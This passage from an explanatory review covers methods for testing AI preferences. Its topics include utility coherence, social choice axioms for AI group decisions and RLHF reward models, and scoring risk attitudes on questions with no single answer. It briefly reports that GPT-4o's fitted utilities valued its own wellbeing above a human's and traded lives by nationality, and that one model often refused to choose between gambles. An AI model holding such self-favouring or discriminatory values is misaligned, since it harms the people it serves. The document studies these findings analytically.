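The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome highly in half the cases and low in the other half. Other language models judged the work without being shown the promised outcome.

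Promising the models an outcome they preferred didn't reliably improve their work. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models were able to do better, since an instruction stressing the importance of doing well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. The promised outcome could also matter, since work done for harmful causes won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no cause attached.

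An accurate ranking also doesn't guarantee that the strength of a model's preferences is consistent. The Thurstonian accuracy score depends only on which option a model chose more often. The price estimates that Ford and colleagues collected, described in the previous section, often differed on the size of a preference even when they matched on which offer was better.

### Coherent systems with bad or trivial goals

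Even a perfect score would not show that a system's goals are good. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A utility function can include those values and still be coherent. An assistant that consistently worked against its users would also satisfy the axioms.

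Coherence doesn't require good judgement either. A system that spends its whole budget on apples at every price satisfies GARP, because it maximises the number of apples. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. The forecast is absurd, but no one can make a Dutch book against the forecaster.

If the tester lets the utility function depend on anything, every policy counts as coherent. Yamin and colleagues point out that a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the model did for each patient and 0 to everything else would explain any pattern of diagnoses. They avoid this by requiring utility to depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. For similar reasons, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats coherence as too weak to identify beliefs inside a model without further evidence.

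Training carries the same risk, because a model trained only to reduce Andrews's penalties could bring them to zero by always buying apples or by becoming certain of one outcome. Andrews therefore proposes adding the penalties to other training signals, which would still have to reward accurate forecasts and good decisions.

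## Testing a system that decides on behalf of a group

An AI system sometimes has to choose for several people who want different things, such as a family planning a holiday or the thousands of people whose judgments shape a chatbot. A system with consistent preferences can still choose badly, for example by following one family member and ignoring the rest. A tester can check for this by giving the system everyone's preferences, changing them in controlled ways and recording how the outcome changes. This method tests the system's behaviour, whereas the voting questions that Raman and colleagues wrote for STEER test whether a model knows the axioms.

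### An AI system as a voting rule

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, describe an AI system as a function:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

X is the input, such as a user's question. P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the outcome. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps secondary school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want to be featured prominently. A student asks what to study if they like video games, and the chatbot lists three computer science degrees. The company that builds the chatbot isn't a stakeholder in this model, because it chooses f.

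For a given question, the stakeholders are like voters and the possible answers are like candidates. But stakeholders give short instructions instead of ranking every possible answer, so the tester needs a way to predict which of two answers each stakeholder would prefer. Bachmann and colleagues suggest methods such as reward models, which score answers. If the prediction is wrong, the tester may blame the system for the error.

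They adapt five axioms to this model:

- *Anonymity*: the outcome stays the same if stakeholders swap preferences with each other.
- *Participation*: stating preferences never gives a stakeholder a worse outcome than staying silent.
- *Unanimity*: if every stakeholder strictly prefers Y₁ to Y₂, and the system could have produced Y₁, it doesn't produce Y₂.
- *Majority*: the same holds if more than half of the stakeholders strictly prefer Y₁.
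- *Pareto efficiency*: the same holds if at least one stakeholder strictly prefers Y₁ and all the others find it at least as good.

Arrow's Pareto condition corresponds to unanimity in this list.

Anonymity is a weak test, because a system that ignores everyone treats them all equally and so passes. Anonymity may also be undesirable, because some people have more at stake than others.

In symbols, participation requires that each stakeholder i finds f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) at least as good as the outcome of the same function without Pᵢ. (The formula printed in the paper has the two sides reversed, which would mean that taking part never helps.) Some well-known voting rules fail this test. Suppose a system repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, and nine votes are in:

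- two votes for x, then y, then z
- three votes for y, then z, then x
- four votes for z, then x, then y

Option x is eliminated first, its two votes pass to y, and y beats z by five to four. If a parents' association with two votes also takes part and ranks x first, y second and z last, y has the fewest first places and is eliminated instead. Its three votes pass to z, and z beats x by seven to four. By voting, the association has changed the winner from its second choice to its last.

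The majority axiom is impossible to satisfy when majority preferences form a cycle, because every outcome then loses to another and any choice the system makes is a violation. A Condorcet winner is an outcome that beats every other in pairwise votes. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of possible responses grows and the number of people stays fixed. A chatbot can write an enormous number of responses, so a tester should apply the majority axiom only to a short list of outcomes and leave out cases where majority preferences form a cycle.

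### From axioms to violation rates

A system whose answers vary at random can't realistically be guaranteed to satisfy an axiom every time, as a voting rule can, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations. For the participation axiom, the tester runs the system on many inputs, with and without each stakeholder's preferences, and records how often including them made the outcome worse for that stakeholder.

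This number needs a baseline. If a system ignores its stakeholders and its answers vary at random, then about half the time a stakeholder will get a worse answer when their preferences are included than when they are left out, even though taking part did them no harm. The tester should also run the system twice with identical preferences and compare the two answers.

Unanimity, majority and Pareto efficiency are harder to measure because they refer to every outcome the system could have produced. Bachmann and colleagues suggest two methods. The first is to sample alternative outcomes and check whether the stakeholders prefer any of them to the actual one. This works only if the sample includes good alternatives, so stakeholders could propose some themselves. The second is to compare the actual outcome with what the system produces when it receives no preferences. If everyone prefers the outcome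 produced without their preferences, there is a problem with how the system uses them.

A system that always gave the same answer, whatever the stakeholders wanted, would pass the second check. A tester should therefore also report how often the stakeholders' preferences changed the outcome, and how often the change benefited the people who stated them. A tester can also miss unfairness by looking only at single answers. A university that offers suitable courses may reasonably be missing from one list of three, but not from every list over a year.

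Bachmann and colleagues ran no experiments, so nobody yet knows what violation rates to expect from these measures.

### Tests for Arrow's conditions

Arrow's conditions are easier to test when the tester writes out each voter's full ranking. With three voters, three options and no ties, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, or profiles, so a tester can use them all. The system reads each profile in a separate conversation and returns a group ranking.

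The test of the Pareto condition uses pairs of options that all three voters rank the same way. At least one such pair exists in 114 of the 216 profiles. A system that ranked the options at random would respect every unanimous preference in 43 per cent of those profiles.

Testing for non-dictatorship requires many profiles, and the literal axiom is too easy to satisfy. A model that followed the first voter in 99 per cent of profiles would pass because it departed from that voter's preferences in the other 1 per cent. A more informative test uses pairs of options on which one voter disagrees with the other two, and counts how often that voter gets their way. The tester should also vary the order in which the prompt lists the voters, since models that favour the first option they read may also favour the first voter.

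Arrow's independence needs pairs of profiles. Here is an example with five voters, scored by the Borda count:

| | Three voters | Two voters | Points for x | Points for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | x, y, z | y, z, x | 6 | 7 |
| After | x, y, z | y, x, z | 8 | 7 |

The two voters on the right have moved z from second place to last. No voter has changed how they rank x against y (three prefer x and two prefer y), but the lead has passed from y to x.

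To run this test on an AI system, the tester submits both profiles of such a pair and checks whether the ranking of x against y changes. The tester should also submit some profiles twice unchanged, because a system that reverses its ranking on 15 per cent of identical repeats will also reverse it on about 15 per cent of altered profiles, even if the alteration makes no difference.

### Why no system can get full marks

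Arrow's theorem guarantees that any fixed rule fails at least one of these tests if the tester uses every profile. The table gives the failure rates of five simple rules for three voters and three options.

| Rule | Produces no ranking | Reverses a unanimous preference | Changes x against y when only z has moved | First voter wins against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
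| Borda count | 0% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Copying the first voter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same ranking every time | 0% | 57% | 0% | 50% |
| A random ranking | 0% | 57% | 50% | 50% |

The second column covers the 114 profiles with a unanimous preference. The third is for a tester who draws the positions of z at random in both profiles, and it includes changes from a tie to a lead.

A perfect score on all four tests would therefore suggest that the tester left out the difficult profiles. Majority voting fails on only 12 of the 216 profiles, so a tester who drew 20 at random would miss all 12 about a third of the time.

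The tester should report the failure rate for each axiom separately, next to the rates for known voting rules. Reversing a unanimous preference is an error in nearly every setting, and so is letting one voter overrule the others because of where that voter appears in the prompt. A 19 per cent failure rate on Arrow's independence axiom is not an error in itself, and may mean that the system works like the Borda count. The tester can check this by comparing the system's rankings with Borda rankings.

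### Language models that combine ratings

Few experiments have tested how language models combine the preferences of a group. The closest ones come from research on recommending films or restaurants to groups. These experiments mostly use ratings instead of rankings, and they test whether a model can apply an aggregation rule or which rule its choices resemble.

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, gave four small models the ratings of 1,000 invented groups and told them which rule to apply. The rules included picking the option with the highest total rating and the one whose lowest rating was highest. Accuracy ranged from 56 per cent for versions of Llama and Gemma to 83 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4, and fell for all four models once there were 100 or more ratings.

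With 200 ratings, Phi-4 chose correctly 53 per cent of the time when the prompt listed them by option, but 24 per cent when it listed them by person. Three worked examples raised its accuracy on the largest groups from 57 to 85 per cent. These models are now old, but a model may still break an axiom because it misread the profile. The tester should therefore first check that the model can apply a named rule to profiles of the same size and layout.

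*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) included such a check. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus applied both rules above without a mistake in 1,500 trials. Those trials had only two users and five options, so they were much easier than the earlier study's trials with the largest groups.

The main experiment used cases where the two rules disagree, such as this one:

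| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, 10, but the first user would hate it. Both users rate option D 4, for a total of 8. Which option they should choose is contested. Du collected 18,000 responses, some to random ratings from 0 to 10 and some to real ratings from pairs of users on the film site MovieLens. The table shows how often each model picked the option with the highest total when the rules selected different options.

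| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, no instruction | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random ratings, model told to choose the method | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, no instruction | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, model told to choose the method | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

The models picked the option with the highest minimum in nearly all the other cases. No model followed one rule throughout, though GPT-5.6 Sol seemed close to always picking the option with the highest total until the ratings came from real people. When Du repeated an identical prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's choice changed in 8 per cent of cases, Qwen's in 10 per cent and Claude's in 20 per cent.

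These figures don't show which rule a model was using, if any. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) lists six common rules for group decisions, one of which picks the option with the highest single rating. In the example, that is also option C. To tell the rules apart, a tester needs profiles on which more of them disagree.

Du's results bear on Pareto efficiency, although Du didn't test Arrow's conditions. If one option is at least as good as another for both users and better for one, it has a higher total and at least as high a minimum. So an option that is the only winner under either rule must be Pareto efficient. The models chose something other than the two winners in at most 2.5 per cent of cases in any setting, so they almost never picked an option that was worse for everyone.

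The models rarely mentioned that the choice depended on the rule. Without instructions, they recommended a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of the cases where the rules disagreed. When the users said that the model should not decide how to trade off their preferences, the models recommended an option only once in 3,600 responses, and otherwise nearly always set out the alternatives and asked the users to decide. Qwen applied this instruction too broadly, failing to recommend the users' shared favourite in 17 per cent of the cases where they had one.

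*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish preferences that settle a decision from those that don't. It warns that a model creates an artificial consensus when it confidently reports a group decision that the preferences don't settle. A test should therefore include some preference profiles that don't determine an answer, where the best response is to say so.

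### Human feedback as an election

Developers also combine people's preferences when they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score. The chatbot then learns to write responses with high scores. When people disagree, the reward model combines their preferences, so it acts as a voting rule.

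Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that someone prefers response a to response b is

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is the score. A response that scores one point higher should win 73 per cent of comparisons. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single scale. If people compare all pairs equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score, ranking responses by score gives the same result as the Borda count.

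*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the consequences with a small model, Gemma 2 2B, trained to name a favourite colour. Three voters ranked the colours blue, red, green, and two ranked them red, green, blue. These are the rankings from the Borda example, with blue as x and red as y. A majority of voters put blue first, but red gets 7 Borda points and blue gets 6. After RLHF on 2,048 comparisons drawn from these voters, the model answered "red" almost every time. When the researchers repeated the training without green as an option, the model answered "blue".

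The researchers called this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives and gave Arrow's definition. But their experiment removed an option, so it tested the group version of menu independence. To test Arrow's condition, they could have kept green and moved it to last place for the two voters who preferred red. Blue would then have had 8 points and red 7, so RLHF should have switched to blue.

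### When training reverses a unanimous preference

The Borda count always respects unanimous preferences, but real reward models can't give every response an arbitrary score, because they have to calculate scores from features of the response in order to score responses nobody has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. It proves that the usual ways of fitting the weights, including Bradley-Terry, can violate the Pareto condition even if every voter's own preferences follow a weighted sum of this kind.

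Their proof uses two groups of voters. The larger group adds the two features together, while the smaller group dislikes the first feature and doesn't care about the second. The table uses a 60–40 split:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward, up to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
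| Near-copy of c | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The groups rank a, b and c in opposite orders, so a beats b and b beats c by the same 60–40 margin. The best-fitting scores are therefore evenly spaced, which is possible only if the second feature has zero weight. Everyone prefers the near-copy to c because of its second feature, but the fitted reward ignores that feature and ranks the near-copy lower. The full proof also adds near-copies of a and b, which barely affect the weights. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out an incorrect value in the published proof but say that correcting it leaves the result intact.

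A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that the failure can still occur if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network. They explain that disagreement between voters limits how large the weights can grow, and that common or large differences between responses have the most influence on how the weights are set. Those differences can then override a small difference that everyone agrees about.

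In their version, the voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation of the Pareto condition means a response can receive a higher reward than another even though it is less helpful and more toxic. The condition is more useful here than with large groups of people, who seldom agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that an idealised data set, in which comparisons cover all directions of difference equally, restores the Pareto condition under suitable assumptions. Such a data set doesn't guarantee agreement with majority preferences, even when those form a consistent ranking.

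These proofs show that violations are possible but not how common they are. Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often they occur using real rankings from groups of five people, who each ranked four statements written by a language model. They fitted a weighted-sum reward model to the rankings of 500 groups at a time. The standard Bradley-Terry method reversed 2.2 per cent of unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of other majority preferences. Their own method, which penalises such reversals directly, reduced these rates to 0.4 and 1.7 per cent.

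The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the researchers counted reversals on the same comparisons they had used for fitting. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that axioms for reward models should distinguish responses and voters seen in training from those that were not. A tester should therefore collect new pairs of responses on which all the annotators agree, and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response they rejected, which would happen half the time if the scores were random.

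Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies the Pareto condition and follows the majority ranking whenever one exists and some set of weights can produce it. The rule fills the ranking from the top down, trying the responses that win the most pairwise votes first. It accepts a response only if some set of weights could put it in that place without reversing a unanimous preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tested this rule on the two groups in the table. The rule met the Pareto condition in every run, which corrected the order of two nearly identical responses at the bottom of the ranking. This did not help the smaller group, because with enough data both the rule and the standard method put response a first, which that group likes least.

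### Lotteries and proportional shares

A system that answers at random can avoid some of these conflicts. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, an old idea from voting theory. A maximal lottery gives each response a probability, chosen so that no other response or lottery would beat it in a majority vote on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. If three voters' preferences form a cycle over three options, each option gets a probability of one third.

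The researchers trained a second copy of Gemma with a method designed to approximate maximal lotteries. This copy answered "blue" whether or not green was an option. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the copy trained with RLHF arbitrarily settled on one colour. Maximal lotteries satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to random choice. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which requires a single ranking for every profile.

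Maximal lotteries can still leave a large minority with nothing. If 51 per cent of people prefer one response and 49 per cent prefer the other, both RLHF and maximal lotteries always give the first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, proposed two axioms to address this:

- *Population-proportional alignment*: the probability of each response must be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. If the fraction is 1, the probabilities match the shares exactly.
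- *Population-bounded manipulability*: there is a limit, which depends on a group's size, to how likely the group can make its favourite response by misreporting its preferences. No group can make its favourite certain unless it is the whole population.

RLHF and maximal lotteries each violate both axioms. One simple rule that satisfies them is to pick a person at random and give their favourite response. Theorists call this random dictatorship, though nobody is a dictator in Arrow's sense, because the chosen person can change from one draw to the next.

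Developers can't train a model to follow this rule using pairwise comparisons alone, because populations with different rankings can produce the same comparisons. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x. Every pairwise vote is tied, and y is nobody's favourite. If the halves instead rank them x, z, y and y, z, x, every vote is still tied, but y is now the favourite of half the population.

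Comparisons do limit what the shares could be. If only 30 per cent of people prefer x to y, x can't be the favourite of more than 30 per cent. Kim and colleagues use these limits to work out which shares are possible, then choose probabilities that fit them. They prove that their method satisfies both new axioms as well as Pareto efficiency and monotonicity, which requires that a response never becomes less likely because someone ranks it higher.

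Kim and colleagues' method can't also satisfy the majority axiom. If annotators split 51–49 between two responses, that axiom requires the system to give the more popular one every time, while proportional alignment requires it to give the other at least occasionally. The method includes a setting that moves the system gradually from one towards the other. Proportional answers make sense for matters of taste, but if 10 per cent of annotators prefer a false answer on a factual question, few users would want to receive it one time in ten.

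## Scoring questions that have no single correct answer

When competent theorists defend different answers, an answer key only reflects its author's position. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, faced a related difficulty when studying how language models handle insurance claims. No list of correct choices existed, and one made by consulting experts would have depended on which experts took part. Judging the decisions by their outcomes wouldn't have worked either, because a good decision can turn out badly by chance.

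Testers can use six methods to score questions that have no single correct answer. The method that needs the weakest assumptions rules out a few answers that almost nobody would defend. The others need stronger assumptions about, for example, which theory is right, which people a model should resemble, or how far to trust a grader.

### Ruling out dominated answers

An admissible set contains all the answers that a test does not count as a violation. The most permissive sensible rule excludes an option only if another option is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Suppose a model chooses among three lotteries:

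- a 50 per cent chance of $40
- a 40 per cent chance of $50
- a 40 per cent chance of $40

A test might offer a model three lotteries: a 40 per cent chance of $40, a higher chance of $40, and a 40 per cent chance of a larger prize. Anyone who prefers more money to less should reject the first, because each of the others improves on it. The choice between the other two depends on attitude to risk, so the test should accept either. A model that answers at random would therefore pass two times out of three.

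The same rule works for groups. In the example from Du's experiment, two users rated five options: A (0, 4), B (4, 2), C (1, 9), D (4, 4) and E (2, 2). Option D is at least as good as A, B and E for both users and better for at least one of them, so only C and D are admissible and the chance rate is 40 per cent.

To compare items with different chance rates, the tester can subtract the chance rate from the pass rate and divide by 1 minus the chance rate. A model with a 90 per cent pass rate then scores 0.70 on items like the lottery question and 0.83 on items like the group question.

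This method can find a broken system, but it rarely distinguishes between working ones. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested passed every question of this kind. The tester also has to decide in advance how to count refusals. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose between a gamble and a safe option. Leaving out the refusals would base its score only on the questions it answered.

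### Scoring patterns of answers

Two questions can each lack a single correct answer even though some combinations of answers to them are inconsistent. In the common-ratio pair, for example, the second question offers the same prizes as the first, with both chances of winning divided by four. A tester can score whether the two answers are consistent, or can mark each answer against a risk-neutral key, which always requires the higher average payoff.

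| First answer | Second answer | Scored by pattern | Risk-neutral key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 for certain | 25% chance of $30 | Pass | Fail |
| 80% chance of $45 | 20% chance of $45 | Pass | Pass |
| $30 for certain | 20% chance of $45 | Fail | Fail |
| 80% chance of $45 | 25% chance of $30 | Fail | Fail |

Random answers pass half the time when scored by pattern and a quarter of the time when scored against an answer key. The key is even less fair if it marks each question separately, because a cautious model that takes the $30 prize both times gets zero out of two, while a model that contradicts itself gets one out of two. Tak and colleagues avoided this kind of key in their test of mixture independence.

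Pass or fail is a crude measure when answers vary, so Helzner proposes a graded one. It assumes that a model chooses each option with a probability proportional to

e^(α × EU),

where EU is the option's expected utility. If α is 0, the model chooses at random, and as α grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best option. In Helzner's simulations, choices revealed α quite precisely but said little about the chooser's beliefs and utilities. A tester could therefore learn how reliably a system pursues its goals without learning what they are. Helzner tried the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two tasks each. It detected an effect of temperature in two of the four cases.

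The formula also shows how a chooser who respects mixture independence can appear to break it. Suppose the utilities of nothing, $30 and $45 are 0, 0.9 and 1, and α is 20. In the first question, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.8, so the chooser takes the $30 about 88 per cent of the time. In the second, they are 0.225 and 0.2, a gap only a quarter as large, so the chooser takes the chance of $30 about 62 per cent of the time. The chooser therefore gives the typical Allais pattern, $30 first and $45 second, in 33 per cent of pairs, and the opposite violation in only 7 per cent. Someone looking at these results might conclude that the chooser especially likes certainty, even though the utilities never change.

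*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* shows that this bias disappears if the randomness instead comes from the chooser drawing a new utility function for each answer. The two violations are then equally common. A tester can guard against the bias by using the two series of questions from the section on building tests, which vary the smaller prize, because noise of the kind in the example doesn't change the amount at which the model takes that prize half the time.

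A pattern of choices that fails a test doesn't always show which axiom was violated. Helzner mentions that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained Allais's choices without giving up independence. Levi's theory gives up completeness instead, because it allows options that a chooser can't compare.

A more general problem is that consistency tests reward rigid answers. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are more consistent because they more often just calculate the average payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was surprisingly insensitive to the size of the payoffs and to legal or moral constraints in the scenario. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its answers depended more on the subject matter. It would score lower on a simple consistency test for this, although it is not irrational to take more risks with game tokens than with someone's health.

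Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish stability under irrelevant changes, such as rewording, from consistency across different kinds of decision. They consider stability desirable in general, but accept that different contexts may call for different attitudes to risk. However, if a system adapts to its context, its behaviour in a test is a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A tester should deduct marks only when a system's choices change in response to something every reasonable chooser would ignore.

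### Scoring against a named theory

A tester can make a contested question conditional by stating the theory or rule to apply. The score is then the share of answers that are correct under that theory or rule. The instruction must include everything needed to apply it. For example, "Choose according to expected utility theory" is incomplete because it leaves out how much the outcomes are worth.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) gave models a complete instruction in a test of patience. Models chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger amount later, and the prompt stated the annual interest rate the user wanted them to apply. At 10 per cent, compounded continuously, $100 now is worth $110.52 in a year, so the model should take the $100 if the later payment is $109 or $110 and wait if it is $111 or $112. The test used amounts this close to the dividing line, so a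 model could not do well by rough guessing.

Such a score measures how well a model calculates and follows instructions. A model that applies a 10 per cent rate perfectly may use 3 per cent when nobody specifies one. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues told models from 2023 and 2024 to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory. The models' answers became more rational by the researchers' standard and less like those of people. Adding further information meant to reduce bias did not help. The improved answers show what those models could do when asked, but not how they would choose for a user who had never heard of expected utility.

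Low scores are ambiguous too, since a model may misunderstand the theory, make an arithmetic error or ignore the instruction. To separate these causes, the tester can ask the model to state the rule and calculate each option's value before it chooses.

### Measuring a position without grading it

Fish and colleagues note that researchers have judged play in games by conflicting standards. Some look for "rational" play and others for cooperation, and a model can't satisfy both in the prisoner's dilemma. A tester can avoid choosing between these standards by reporting where a model's behavior falls between them and letting readers judge whether that suits their purpose.

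One simple measure is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a chooser finds as good as a gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues gave models a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 tokens, asking about each of the eleven amounts 50 times. OpenAI's full-size models became less cautious over time, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers count 9.49 as risk-neutral even though the gamble pays 10 tokens on average. This makes sense if the model prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but takes a guaranteed 10, because the estimated switching point is then about 9.5.

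The certainty equivalent of Claude Opus 5 moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven amounts together or separately. Those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not move at all. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure variation, so higher numbers mean less stability.)

Buchanan and Foster estimated attitudes to risk from choices between investment portfolios. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

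V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A β of 0 means that the model looks only at the expected return, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Estimates for the twelve models ran from about 0.003 for two versions of Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3. GPT-4o came out at 0.007 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.005.

These differences are large enough to change decisions. Suppose a model must choose between a portfolio that returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent and one that returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30 per cent. With a β of 0.003, the portfolios are worth about 6.6 and 8.9, so the model takes the riskier one. With a β of 0.011, they are worth about 2.9 and 0.5, so it takes the safer one. Both choices are compatible with expected utility theory.

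The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its scores for the two options matched a chosen β. They aimed for 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and 0.0045. On new portfolios, the two trained copies had estimated β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. The researchers reported that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but if the printed standard errors are right, this is wrong, because both estimates miss by more than three standard errors. The misses are still tiny compared with the differences between models.

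A greater concern is that β can depend on the wording. Buchanan and Foster repeated their estimates with a compact layout and with more neutral sentences:

| Model | Original wording | Compact layout | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |

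The compact layout made the untrained Llama nearly as risk-neutral as the copy trained to be risk-neutral. Ministral was the most cautious of the twelve models in the original wording, but in the compact layout it was slightly less cautious than Gemma 4. Asking for an explanation before the choice lowered β for Llama and Ministral and raised it for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. A single number for a model's attitude to risk is therefore misleading unless the tester also reports how much it varies between prompts.

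Fish and colleagues built such checks into what they call litmus tests, which measure how a model trades off conflicting goals. Each test produces three scores:

- The *litmus score* is the model's position between the goals.
- The *reliability score* measures how consistently the model takes that position.
- The *competency score* measures how well the model pursues a single goal when the prompt specifies one.

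In the patience test, the litmus score is the interest rate that best fits the model's choices when the prompt doesn't mention a rate. Suppose a model chooses between $100 now and a larger payment in a year, for each whole-dollar payment from $101 to $120. It always takes the $100 when the later payment is $105 or less, waits 25 per cent of the time for $106 and 75 per cent of the time for $107, and always waits for more. The best fit is a chooser who never waits for $106 or less and always waits for $107 or more, which implies a rate of about 6 per cent. The model differs from that chooser by 25 percentage points at two of the 20 amounts, an average of 2.5 points, so its reliability is 0.975.

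If reliability is 1 minus this average difference, choosing by coin toss scores 0.5 rather than 0, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. A model that always chooses to wait, even for only one extra dollar, scores a perfect 1.

The researchers tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. All except Gemini 1.5 Pro had competency scores of at least 0.90 and reliability scores of at least 0.80 on patience, and newer models tended to be more reliable. Adding one of 36 names for the user hardly affected the implied interest rates of the six models tested this way. Adding a name changes the prompt less than rewording the options does, so this finding doesn't contradict Buchanan and Foster's results.

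A second litmus test is about efficiency and equality. The model assigns tasks to four workers over 30 rounds and has two goals: to maximise the company's revenue and to minimise differences in pay. Giving the biggest tasks to the most productive workers raises revenue but widens the pay gap. Paying everyone equally costs about 30 per cent of the highest possible revenue. A litmus score of 1 means the model chose maximum efficiency, and 0 means maximum equality.

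Reliability in this test is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's scores, so even a model whose scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 would get about 0.71. Twelve of the 16 models had reliability scores of at least 0.80. Claude 4.1 Opus did not, because all its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. Its average would suggest a middle position that none of its runs took.

The published formula for the litmus score combines revenue and the pay gap without putting them on the same scale. With the study's settings, revenue ranges from 72,000 under equal pay to about 104,000, while the pay gap ranges only from 0 to about 3,200, so revenue almost entirely determines the score. A model that earned 88,000 would score 0.50 whether the pay gap was 1,400 or 2,200. Testers can give equality a real influence by first dividing each measure by its own range.

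Fish and colleagues also checked whether the scores were linked to behaviour outside the test. Developers whose models favoured equality tended to have models that Americans rated as leaning more towards the Democratic Party. The comparison covered only four developers, so it is only weak evidence that the scores reflect a tendency that extends beyond the test.

### Comparing models with people and with an ideal chooser

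Another method is to compare a model's choices with those of a reference group. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge and colleagues compared 20 models, six of them intermediate training versions, with 360 people in the United States and with an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher average payoff. The study used three pairs of lotteries, each presented once as gains and once as losses. The last column of the table adds a cautious chooser whose utility is the square root of the payoff.

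| Option A | Option B | Higher average payoff | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A | B |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A | B |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B | B |

For each version of a question, the researchers calculated how often a model and people chose a given option. They measured the correlation between these two rates across all versions, and the average squared difference between them. The two measures can give different results. If people choose A 60 per cent of the time in some versions and 40 per cent in others, a model that always chooses A in the first group and never in the second correlates perfectly with them, even though its answers are far more decisive. Ge and colleagues relied mainly on correlation but report that both measures usually led to the same conclusions.

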